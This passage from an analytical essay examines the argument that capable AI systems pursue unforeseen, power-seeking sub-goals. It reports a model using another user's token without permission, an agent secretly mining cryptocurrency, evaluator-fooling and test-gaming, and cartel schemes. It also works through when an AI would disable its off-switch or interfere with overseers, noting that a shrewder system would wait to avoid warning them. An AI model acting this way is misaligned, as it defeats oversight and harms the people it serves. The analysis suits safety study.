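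The second answer is surely right for a system whose goal concerns the outside world. The coffee robot would avoid both Dreamland and being switched off because it can't deliver coffee in either state. This reply supports the argument for self-preservation in such cases, but it depends on the robot's goal, so it doesn't defend the claim that we can predict an agent's behaviour by counting states while knowing nothing about its goals.

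### Why rearranged goals may not matter

Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearranged versions of them. Suppose a man can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Half of the possible arrangements of those numbers favour robbery. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three quarters of the arrangements favour a crime. But adding these options makes him no more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random.

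If an agent is content to shut down, most rearrangements of its values may favour staying on. But this shows that the agent was lucky to end up with its present values only if training could easily have produced the others. Thorstad expects that even imperfect training would teach a superintelligence enough about morality that it would rather eliminate itself than disempower humanity.

A defender can say that the theorems describe what to expect when we don't know what training has produced. If we have little evidence about a system's goals, it matters which goals would make shutdown attractive, and a developer who wants to rely on shutdown needs some reason to think the system's goals are among them. Tarsney defends the theorems only in this conditional form. He does not claim that real systems will have anything like random goals, and he allows that they may predictably have values that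 make them uninterested in power.

Thorstad is right, then, that the count is not the probability that any particular system will seek power. To derive that probability from the count, we would need evidence that training selects goals largely regardless of whether they favour shutdown. None of the theorems provides this evidence, because none models how a system acquires its values.

### When power becomes easier to predict

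Many options can't be ranked by power, but Tarsney argues that absolute power is an exception. An agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would achieve the highest utility possible, whatever its goals. Nobody could have quite that much power. But small changes in the probabilities an agent can give to outcomes change its expected utility only slightly, so nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive to both the easy-to-please agent and the hard-to-please agent.

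If a superintelligence had a good chance of reaching such a position, most goals would therefore give it a reason to try, unless it already had excellent prospects or stood to lose a great deal by trying. A superintelligence surrounded by people and other systems of similar strength would have little hope of controlling everything, and the attempt would be risky and might lose it things it valued. Knowing that power is useful would then help us much less in predicting its behaviour.

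An agent might also have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. Tarsney accepts that a strong enough aversion could outweigh any benefit, so no sub-goal would be absolutely convergent if we allowed such preferences. But if we know nothing about the agent, it is just as likely to be attracted to power, so the general tendency to seek power might still hold.

An agent can have great power, in the sense these theorems use, without taking power away from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept whatever toppings any one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. They come into conflict when they want different toppings and won't give way, because one person can then be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others can't prevent it.

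Thorstad similarly notes that, under Turner and colleagues' definition, an agent that wants to save the whales will seek power by trying to put itself in a better position to save them, which may do people no harm. Disempowering humanity might even reduce an agent's options, since there would be fewer others to interact with. Tarsney leaves open when disempowering others would itself be a convergent sub-goal.

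## In what sense would the sub-goals be unforeseen?

Premise 5 is that the designers have not foreseen and excluded all of the system's plans. This appears at first to conflict with the rest of the argument, because Omohundro and Bostrom have published lists of the sub-goals they expect. A designer who has read them should not be surprised when a system tries to stay switched on or gather resources.

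But a designer can foresee the kind of sub-goal without foreseeing the plan. She might expect the coffee robot to protect itself, yet not guess that it will do this by sending the person nearest the switch on an errand. She can also foresee the plan without knowing when it will become worthwhile for the robot. At a discount factor of 0.9, disabling the switch becomes worthwhile once the robot estimates its chance of being switched off at more than 10%, and she may be unable to read that estimate. The timing also depends on when the robot becomes able to carry out the plan.

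Suppose a system might adopt any of 1,000 plans, all equally likely as far as we know, and 900 of them involve acquiring more computing power. We can be 90% sure that it will acquire computing power, but only 0.1% sure that it will follow any particular plan. If we forbid ten of the 900, and the system picks from the remaining plans, the chance that it acquires computing power falls only to 89.9%. Knowing the kind of sub-goal is still useful, because we can watch for unusual use of computing power without having guessed which plan is behind it.

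### Predicting the result but not the moves

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that as a planner gets stronger, its specific plans become harder to predict, but some properties of the outcome become easier to predict. They are replying to the objection that a superintelligence would be inherently unpredictable, so nobody can say anything about what it would do, which they think confuses these two kinds of unpredictability. A weak chess player can't tell where a powerful program will move next, but can be very confident about who will win. Benson-Tilsen and Soares treat convergent sub-goals in the same way, because "gather resources" covers a large class of strategies, just as "reach a won position" covers a huge number of positions.

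Yudkowsky discusses the puzzle in *Belief in Intelligence*, on the site Read the Sequences. He can't predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, or those of an ordinary grandmaster. For either player, he can only guess the best move he can find himself, so his predictions for the two are identical. His belief that Kasparov is better must therefore be about the result of a game between them.

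He gives a second example, in which a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive, and would be equally confident if the friend lived in another part of the city. His confidence depends on believing that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the roads.

A reader quoted in *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence* objected that coins, which aren't intelligent, have the same property. Nobody can predict one toss, but 10,000 tosses of a fair coin give between 4,900 and 5,100 heads about 95% of the time.

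*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, answers this with a thought experiment. Before each move by Deep Blue, you write down how likely you think every legal move is. A player called RandomBlue then picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You have the same expectations about the next move of both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. If you were predicting the total number of heads in a series of coin tosses, your forecast would follow from your forecasts of the individual tosses, but your forecast of the result against Deep Blue also depends on the belief that it chooses moves because they lead to a win.

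If RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably blundered, but if Deep Blue does, it has probably found something you missed, and you should expect to lose sooner. So a supervisor shouldn't assume that a very capable system has made a mistake when it does something inexplicable. This reasoning fails in very simple games, such as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best play.

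### When the destination is unknown

*Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, extends the point from Stockfish to AI systems that act in the real world. The smarter they are, the easier it is to predict that they will achieve whatever goal they are pursuing.

Predicting that a trained system will achieve its goal is much less informative than predicting that a chess program will win, because we know what counts as winning in chess. The system's final goal may differ from the objective it was trained on, and then all we know about the outcome is that the system will probably get something we can't identify. In Yudkowsky's second example, a passenger who doesn't know whether the driver is going to the airport or the coast can't predict where the car will end up, but she can predict that the driver will stop for fuel if the tank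 is nearly empty.

Arbital makes a similar claim about superintelligence, that we may be more certain of an agent's strategies than of its goals. Its article *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a traveller who finds a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. The traveller has no idea what the structure is for, but concludes that somebody built it for a purpose, because moving material and energy efficiently would help with so many goals.

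The traveller has an easier task than the designer, because the traveller only has to explain cables that are already there. The designer has to predict them before anything exists, knowing only that they would be useful for many goals, and Gallow's results show how weak that evidence can be.

Arbital also warns against predictions that are too specific. "Acquire resources" is a reasonable guess at a sub-goal, because doing without resources is unlikely to be the better strategy, but "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes" is a poor one, because there is probably a better way to get them.

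If we do know the goal, a plan we have thought of can set a minimum for how well a superintelligence should achieve it. Suppose we can see that an unopposed paperclip maximiser could make 10⁵⁵ paperclips by spreading through space. Arbital argues that a superintelligent one should make at least that many, whatever method it uses. But its designer still wouldn't know whether that method would be better or worse for people than the plan we thought of.

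### Sub-goals, specification gaming and side effects

An unforeseen sub-goal is a means that the designers did not expect. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* describes a case from Anthropic's tests of that model. Researchers asked it to make a pull request (a proposal to change shared code) on GitHub, but it didn't have the credentials. Instead of asking for access, it found another user's access token and used it without permission. Getting the token was a step towards the pull request the researchers wanted.

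In specification gaming, the result is unforeseen. *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised that face and earned the reward without any stacking.

Unlike a sub-goal, a side effect contributes nothing to the score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention an imaginary system that tries to cure cancer and builds so many robotic laboratories that it harms the biosphere. Building the laboratories is a sub-goal, but the harm is a side effect because the research would go just as well without it.

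The same action can be both a sub-goal and part of specification gaming. A program that deletes the answer key so that an examiner gives it full marks uses an unexpected means to reach an unintended result. The distinction between the two depends on how much we include in the intended task. If "make a pull request" implies "with your own credentials", the model that borrowed a token was gaming its instructions too. The distinction still helps us choose a remedy. A better reward would have fixed the Lego task, but a system with exactly the right final goal could still pursue it by means that nobody wanted.

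Surprise alone doesn't mean anything has gone wrong. Krakovna and colleagues place the Lego trick on the same spectrum as Move 37, a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts and helped it beat the champion Lee Sedol. They know of no objective way to separate the two types of solution. Designers want systems that find solutions they wouldn't have thought of, so they can't solve the problem by eliminating surprises.

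### What researchers failed to foresee

Many of the early examples come from digital evolution. An evolutionary algorithm copies a program or design, changes the copies at random, keeps those that score best on a fitness function, and repeats. Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers in the field for stories of unexpected results. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018).

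Several involve GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores each candidate by the tests it passes. In one experiment, the researchers tested a sorting program by checking whether its output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counted as in order. In another, the tests compared each program's output with the correct answers, which were stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the way the researchers had written the test meant that it and every other candidate then got perfect scores.

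At a 1997 university competition in five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board, one student entered an evolved neural network. It won many games by choosing a square extremely far away. The other programs tried to enlarge their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed.

Random variation produced these tricks and selection kept them, without any of the programs planning anything. The stories are therefore evidence for premise 5 but not for premise 2 or premise 4. They are a collection of the best anecdotes, so we can't use them to estimate how often such things happen. Lehman and colleagues define surprise relative to what the experimenters expected, and warn that many of the results look obvious afterwards. This matters because premise 5 depends on what designers actually foresee, not on what someone could have foreseen.

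By 2020, DeepMind's catalogue held around 60 examples of specification gaming. In Coast Runners, a boat-racing game, the designers rewarded an agent for hitting green blocks along the course, and it went round in circles hitting the same ones instead of finishing. Other agents exploited faults in simulators. Krakovna and colleagues argue that similar failures can happen in the real world, even though it has no simulator faults, because the underlying problem is that designers make assumptions without noticing them. The designers of a traffic system, for example, might assume that the routing software has no security holes.

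*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a more recent case of the problem, a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for finding mathematical constructions. When a verifier tested a condition such as positivity only at selected points, AlphaEvolve could exploit the gaps between them.

A stranger case occurred during the training of ROME, an AI agent for programming and other computer tasks. Its developers describe the incident in *Let It Flow* (2025), and Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) identifies them as a team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba. A firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the team first suspected an intruder or a faulty setting. They then matched the alerts to times when the agent was running code, and found that it had opened a hidden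 connection to an outside computer and used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

This is good evidence of unforeseen behaviour, but weaker evidence of an unforeseen sub-goal. Nobody had asked for the mining, and the agent didn't need it to complete its tasks, so it isn't clear what goal the mining served. The developers call such events "instrumental side effects", which doesn't settle the question. The agent may have had some use for the money, or training may have accidentally reinforced a pointless activity.

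A business simulation gives a clearer example. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which a model runs a vending-machine company for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Anyone who had read Omohundro could have predicted that a profit-maximising system might seek control over others, but probably not this particular scheme. The instructions told the model to do whatever it took to maximise its balance, so the example is better evidence of how a model pursues a hard target than of how it behaves without one.

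### Why a list of prohibitions may not be enough

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why forbidding a bad plan may fail even when designers find it. If a search has settled on plan X and the designers add a penalty for X, the next-best plan may be a slight variant that the penalty doesn't cover.

Suppose the coffee robot has a 30% chance of being switched off and a discount factor of 0.9. Delivering the coffee straight away is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and each of the plans below takes one extra step.

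| Plan | Remaining chance of being switched off | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the switch | 0% | 0.81 |
| Shut the door to the room with the switch | 5% | 0.77 |
| Send the person nearest the switch on an errand | 15% | 0.69 |
| Take a quieter corridor | 25% | 0.61 |

If the designers forbid disabling the switch, the robot shuts the door. If they forbid that too, it sends the person away. If they also forbid sending the person away, it delivers the coffee normally, because taking the quieter corridor isn't worth the delay. Prohibitions can therefore work, but only if they cover every one-step plan that reduces the chance of being switched off to less than about 22%, and the designers have thought of three such plans.

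In Arbital's longer story, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, and the programmers add a penalty. It moves on to cocaine, then to inventing a drug that the penalties don't cover, then to paying humans to administer heroin. After each new penalty, it returns to harmless work until its abilities grow again. Harmless behaviour at one level of ability therefore doesn't show that the penalties cover every harmful strategy the AI might find later.

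Arbital gives three conditions for sub-goals to be unforeseen. The system must search for whatever satisfies its criterion, the domain must be too complicated for anyone to check all the neighbouring plans, and the designers must be unable to state exactly which outcomes are good. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition because we can examine every square. Chess fails the third because the rules define a win exactly.

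One of Lehman and colleagues' anecdotes follows the same pattern at first. Charles Ofria was studying self-replicating digital organisms and wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it outpaced its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating while it lasted. When he changed the test so that they couldn't recognise it, they evolved to randomise whether they performed the tasks that sped up replication, which gave them a fair chance of passing. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

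Ofria's last fix succeeded because it measured what he cared about where it happened, instead of blocking one more way of evading the test. GenProg's users also eventually got properly repaired programs, after changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour. These cases count against the idea that patching always fails. But the researchers could rerun their experiments as often as they liked, and nothing in the experiments could stop them from changing the rules.

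A model's search can move to a similar plan even after the model has recognised that the first may be prohibited. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that, during a vending simulation, a recent language model recognised that price-fixing could break US competition law. It later proposed similar coordination, in which competitors would divide up the products between them or agree on minimum prices.

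The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed with the reasoning in Arbital's article but doubted that sensible people would build such a system. He thought maximising an explicit goal minus a list of penalties "looks totally doomed", so he took the problem as a reason to avoid explicit goals. The article's author expected that advanced systems would still end up maximising something over a rich set of options. The dispute is therefore as much about premise 1 as about premise 5.

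### What designers can do instead

An alternative is to list what the system may do instead of what it may not. Arbital recommends this approach, which is why chess engines are safe. It assumes that the designers know what the permitted actions can lead to, and that the system can't get around the limits. The first assumption failed with the evolved noughts-and-crosses player, which crashed its opponents just by naming squares on a board. The second failed with ROME, which was trained in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that was supposed to contain it.

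Developers do restrict agents in this way. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes access controls that the Chinese company DeepSeek uses in training to limit behaviour that compromises tasks or disrupts their environments. But limits on a general-purpose agent are hard to get exactly right. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that agents had acted beyond the scope of its tests in 10 of 122 runs. Tighter limits would also make an agent less useful, since much of its value comes from its ability to do things nobody listed.

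Designers can also require the system to submit its plans for approval. They then only have to recognise a bad plan when they see it, not think of it in advance. This assumes that the plan is complete and matches what the system will do, and that the reviewers can judge its consequences. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was trained with human feedback to grasp an object. It put its hand between the object and the camera, which made it look to the evaluators as if it was holding the object. Reviewing a much stronger planner would be harder still. A reviewer who couldn't see why some of Deep Blue's best moves were good would have to reject them or approve them on trust.

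A third approach is to train general restraint, so that the system avoids harmful means that no one has listed. ROME's developers did this after the mining incident, creating training data about staying within limits, avoiding harmful actions and being open about what the agent had done. The approach depends on restraint learned in familiar situations carrying over to plans the designers never imagined, which are the subject of premise 5.

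Arbital doubted that a set of examples could teach this. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated boundary, and the boundary of "harmful" is surely more complicated. Language models weaken this objection because they learn many human concepts from text before anyone trains them to be careful. Opus 5 didn't need a list to recognise illegal price-fixing, but it didn't consistently act on that knowledge when doing so would reduce profit.

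Training can strengthen that tendency, at least for a time. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no instances in that model of the deceptive and power-seeking behaviour seen in several earlier Anthropic models. The model also joined fewer price cartels and earned less money. The tactics returned with Fable 5, whose results Andon Labs published less than two weeks later.

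## How powerful must the optimiser be?

Premise 4 requires a system that is strong enough to find and carry out plans its designers would not want, and it requires those plans to pay. "Strong enough" is vague. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, a blog post from 2008, Yudkowsky proposed a unit for it. We list all the outcomes that could have happened, rank them by how much the system prefers them, and count those at least as good as the one it achieved:

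optimisation power in bits = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

If 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good, by the system's preferences, as the one it achieved, its optimisation power is 10 bits, because halving 1,024 ten times gives 1. Each further bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good. We need to know what the system prefers but not how it works, so the measure can apply to a search program, a trained network or a person.

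An optimiser's measured power depends heavily on how we count outcomes. Suppose the coffee arrives in just one of the 1,024 outcomes, and we then split that outcome into 512 equally good ones, one for each position of the cup's handle. The robot hasn't changed, but 512 of 1,535 outcomes now count as success, so its measured power falls from 10 bits to about 1.6. We could weight outcomes by their probability instead, but then we need a baseline, such as what would have happened without the robot. If a colleague would have brought the coffee half the time anyway, a delivery by the robot counts as only 1 bit. In a single case, the measure also counts luck as power, so someone who wins a one-in-a-million lottery scores about 20 bits.

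A total in bits also doesn't show in which domains a system is powerful. Stockfish can steer a chess game towards a very small set of outcomes, but it can't steer events in an office. For premise 4, it is more useful to ask how likely the system is to succeed at a particular unwelcome plan, and how likely success would have to be for the plan to be worth attempting.

### When interfering pays

Suppose a system that leaves people alone has a 0.1 probability of being stopped and otherwise finishes its task, so it finishes with probability 0.9. It could instead interfere with whoever might stop it. If this works, which has probability *r*, the system is certain to finish; if it fails, people notice and end the task. Interfering therefore raises the system's chance of finishing only if *r* exceeds 0.9.

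A system with an *r* of 0.6 will leave people alone and one with an *r* of 0.95 will interfere, although both have the same objective and neither cares about the people. Someone who tested only the weaker system would see perfect cooperation. That result would be accurate for the weaker system but would provide no information about the stronger one, since the weaker one held back only because of the odds.

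The threshold moves a long way when the numbers change.

| Situation | Interfering pays only if *r* exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of being stopped | 0.90 |
| 1% chance of being stopped | 0.99 |
| 50% chance of being stopped | 0.50 |
| 10% chance, and interfering costs 5% of the value of a finished task | 0.95 |
| 10% chance, and interfering costs 10% or more | never pays |
| 10% chance, and failure brings a penalty as large as the reward for finishing | 0.95 |
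| Ten tasks in a row, with a 10% chance before each of being stopped for good | 0.59 |
| A hundred tasks in a row, on the same terms | 0.09 |

The last two rows compare interfering once, at the start, with never interfering. A system that leaves people alone finishes about 5.9 of its ten tasks on average. One that interferes finishes 10 × *r* on average, so interfering is worthwhile if *r* is above 0.59. A clumsy system with a hundred tasks has more reason to interfere than a brilliant system with only one. Discounting has the opposite effect, because the delay from a single attempt can outweigh its benefit, as it did for the coffee robot.

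So ability is only part of premise 4. Small drawbacks are enough to deter a very strong system from pursuing unforeseen sub-goals if it cares only about one short task, while a long horizon can lead even a weak system to pursue them.

A system also acts on its own estimate of *r*, the probability that interference succeeds, and that estimate may be wrong. If the true figure is 0.6 but the system puts it at 0.95, it will interfere and fail four times in ten, and its developers will learn that it is willing to interfere. A system with better judgement would wait until it was likely to succeed, so its developers would get no such warning beforehand.

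### The abilities behind the number

To interfere with people or take resources from them, a system needs several abilities at once. It needs broad knowledge, since a plan might involve computer security, accounting and office politics. It also has to plan far ahead, find another route when one is blocked, and carry out the steps without mistakes.

Weakness in any of these can lower *r*. If a plan needs all four, and each holds independently with probability 0.95, the plan succeeds with probability 0.81, below the threshold of 0.9. Execution is especially demanding. A 100-step plan succeeds 37% of the time if each step works 99% of the time, and 90% of the time if each works 99.9% of the time. A system can raise its success rate from 37% to 90% by noticing and repairing nine in ten of its mistakes, even if it makes just as many.

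*Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, a 2024 report by researchers at MIRI, argues that useful work will require these abilities together, for much the same reason that *The Problem* gives for expecting persistence and flexibility together. Nobody can write out in advance the steps of a project like curing cancer or the Manhattan Project, so people have to specify the outcome and let the system work out how to reach it. The report concludes that a system able to do this will behave roughly as if it pursued outcomes, and that it could be dangerous without being superintelligent or goal-directed in every situation.

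This is a good argument that persistence and planning will come with the ability to do large research projects. It doesn't settle what the system will be persistent about. A scientist can pursue an experiment relentlessly and still give it up at once if the ethics committee rejects it. The report lists similar constraints, such as disgust or a rule against killing, that don't work by aiming at outcomes.

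### Does the world reward long plans?

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accepted that AI would surpass people in many fields but doubted that these would include long-range strategy. They also thought that people would have help from their own AI systems against a hostile AI, and that most discussions wrongly left this help out. These systems would have short-term goals, meaning goals whose results, such as a bridge design or a piece of software, someone can judge on their merits. In their view, people would lose control only if systems with long-term goals dominated both people and these tools.

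Their main reason for doubting this is that the world is chaotic. A sophisticated weather model beats simple rules by a wide margin over a few days, but its lead shrinks over longer forecasts, until no forecast beats the seasonal average. If companies and countries behave in the same way, extra intelligence will help very little beyond a certain horizon. Planning many moves and countermoves ahead works in chess because the pieces move predictably.

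Barak and Edelman cite as evidence the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Doctors scored 1.2 standard deviations above the average, while chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above it and members of parliament 0.7. The executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If fast information processing were the key to leading a large organisation, Barak and Edelman would expect such leaders to come from the top 0.1%.

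They also expected long plans to be hard to learn. Suppose a system gets its reward only at the end of a task, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. About 37% of attempts reach the end of a 100-step task, but only about 4 in 100,000 reach the end of a 1,000-step task, so the system gets almost no rewards to learn from. AlphaZero could go back to a position and try another move, which isn't possible in most real-world situations.

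Finally, they considered the "cognitive superpowers" that Bostrom thinks a superintelligence might have. They granted that it might excel at hacking, technological research and economic productivity, which are work for engineers and scientists more than for leaders. They were sceptical about social manipulation, since being much cleverer than a dog is little help in persuading the dog to give up a bone.

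One reader replied that an AI needs only one long plan that gives it a large advantage, so showing that most such plans fail is not enough. Another objected that scientists have long-term goals too. For example, the mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a proof of the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone knew the approach would work, and Grigori Perelman eventually completed it.

The bigger weakness of the weather analogy is that a plan can succeed without a long-range forecast. A sailor who can't predict the wind three weeks ahead can still cross an ocean by adjusting the sails every day. Unpredictability also makes money, allies and spare computers more valuable, because they help with whatever happens next. Chaos is therefore a strong objection to the intricate secret scheme but a weak one to the simple sub-goals on Omohundro's list. The Swedish figures are also weak evidence, because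 they compare people within a narrow range of ability, and boards choose executives for many other qualities.

One of Barak and Edelman's own points supports the other side. They argued that an AI could not improve itself without limit by rewriting its code, because performance depends on data and computing power. If so, they added, becoming more intelligent might mainly require acquiring resources. A system with the goal of becoming more intelligent would then have more reason to acquire them.

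Barak and Edelman's description of AI is out of date. In 2022 they could write that reinforcement learning had achieved very little outside games and other simple settings. Developers have since used it to train language models to reason and to work as agents. The problem of dead ends remains, but a model already trained on a vast amount of text succeeds often enough at the start to have something to learn from. The vending-machine simulations are a small, artificial test of the AI chief executive that Barak and Edelman thought no sensible board would trust.

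The point about the contest still holds. In the threshold example, *r* is the chance of success against the people and tools the system will face. If the monitoring systems improve as fast as the system they watch, *r* may never reach 0.9.

### Must superiority be complete?

Chess suggests that premise 4 may also hold for systems short of full superintelligence. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, a post on LessWrong, shows a position in which White has extra pieces, including rooks, but no way through. Black can move the king back and forth for ever. Chess players call this a fortress, and a beginner can see that it is a draw. Stockfish rates the position as winning for White until its search reaches the point where the fifty-move rule ends the game, and Leela does no better.

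The post's author once came across such a fortress while solving puzzles, about ten moves into a line the engine recommended, so the weakness is not limited to artificial positions. Even so, Stockfish is rated about 3,700, over 800 points above the highest rating any human has reached, and a player with that advantage takes about 99% of the points. A commenter explained that nobody had fixed the fault because every change to Stockfish must pass a test over a long series of games, and detecting fortresses had not won enough games to justify the extra code.

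A game-playing system's blind spot matters only if an opponent can steer the game into it. Anyone hoping to contain a powerful system by relying on something it can't do should ask whether they could create a situation that exposes that weakness, and whether the system would let them.

Chess also shows the limits of superior skill. In November 2020, the engine Komodo beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, after starting two pawns down, but a large enough handicap should make an engine lose. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500 and the value of a pawn at about 200 points. Without its queen, AlphaZero would play like someone rated about 1,500, and a grandmaster rated 2,500 should beat it easily.

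That is an estimate, not a match result. It multiplies the effect of one pawn by ten, and the effect may not grow in proportion. An engine trained for such games might also learn to set traps for weaker opponents, which AlphaZero had no reason to do. Still, the rule fits the Komodo game, since losing 400 points would leave a top engine well ahead of Nakamura. There must also be some handicap that no amount of skill can overcome. When only the two kings remain, for example, neither side can give checkmate, so Stockfish can do no better than a child.

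A newly built superintelligence would start with a handicap, because people would own its computers, control the electricity and do most of the physical work. The size of the handicap would depend largely on what they gave the system. A system with a bank account, administrator access and a thousand employees who follow its emailed instructions would have a fairly small handicap.

How powerful the optimiser must be also depends on the game. A commenter on the second post suggested comparing noughts and crosses, chess and Go. Perfect play at noughts and crosses can't beat a careful child, because there are so few strategies to discover. A richer game gives a better player more chances to find something the opponent has missed, and the real world is far richer than Go. Acting in the real world is also slower. The forum post predicts that even a superintelligence asked to design a fusion power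 plant would have to run experiments and improve its designs step by step, because it would not know in advance how its ideas would work out. People could see much of that activity and might have time to respond.

### How long current systems can work, and how steadily

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the length of task that an agent can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on mostly software tasks, run the agent on the same tasks, and fit a curve to find the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) put this length at about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that the figure for the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours. The plausible range was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because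 the model could already do nearly all the tasks in the test.

This is rapid growth in planning and persistence, two of the abilities behind *r*. But a 50% success rate is far below the 90% that interfering required in the first example. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every hour of work, a model that completed 14.5-hour tasks 50% of the time would reach 90% only on tasks of about 2.2 hours. The tasks also have clear goals, and nobody is trying to stop the agent.

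In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that fails does so in the same direction each time, as it would if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or inconsistently. They gave models the same problems many times and split the errors into bias, which is the error that remains in the average answer, and variance, which is the scatter around that average. They called the share of error due to variance *incoherence*.

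On science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety, the models became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or acted. Larger models tended to be more coherent on easy problems, but on hard ones they were often no better and sometimes less coherent. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimiser one step at a time. As the networks grew, their grasp of the objective improved faster than their ability to pursue it consistently. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody wanted.

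The study is real evidence against picturing today's models as miniature maximisers, and variance of this kind makes a 100-step scheme less likely to succeed. But incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when the variance stays the same. Suppose a small model has a bias of 0.8 and a variance of 0.2, in units of squared error, and a larger one has a bias of 0.1 and the same variance. Incoherence rises from 20% to 67%, although the larger model is no more erratic and makes less than a third of the total error. Variance is also easier to reduce than bias, since a system can try several times and compare the answers, and the researchers found that combining attempts did reduce it. Their models date from 2025, and none of the tests lasted for weeks.

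### Minsky's machine

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that a program told to prove the Riemann hypothesis might take over all the resources of Earth to build more powerful supercomputers. Russell and Peter Norvig repeat the suggestion in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. In the version in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the machine converts the whole solar system. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how closely we can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. It made a good example because proving it seems a harmless objective but was very hard.

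On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he found with the company's model Claude. He wrote the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the next day that the statement and the proof are correct.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the collaboration. He says he had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. His timeline covers less than six weeks, from OpenAI's announcement of a related result on 6 October to 16 November. He first said the written argument was over 250,000 pages long, then admitted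 he was joking. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real figure as about 60,000.

Alpöge has not said how much computing power the search took, as Grey Enlightenment complains in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026). But Sutherland reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the fastest independent program for checking the result needed about 50 gigabytes of memory and under four minutes on a 64-thread machine.

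The search did not require converting a planet into computers, and other problems give a rough idea of what it may have cost. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) estimates that AI systems solved nine open problems for an average of about $110 each in computing, and that OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids, cost about $2.7 million. These estimates are very uncertain because the companies release little data. But even a hundred times the Navier–Stokes figure would be $270 million, and Anthropic had raised $81 billion on the stock market that same week (ABC News, *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, 2026).

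Minsky's example assumes that the proof would need enormous resources, but a machine could have reason to seize computers even if it didn't. Suppose a machine has a 50% chance of finding a proof with the computers it already has, and would be certain to find one with all the computers on Earth. If an attempt to seize them succeeds with probability *r* and otherwise ends the work, the attempt improves the machine's chance of finding a proof only if *r* exceeds 0.5. If the machine already has a 99% chance, *r* must exceed 0.99. The incentive is therefore strongest for a machine that is good at seizing computers but unlikely to find the proof without them.

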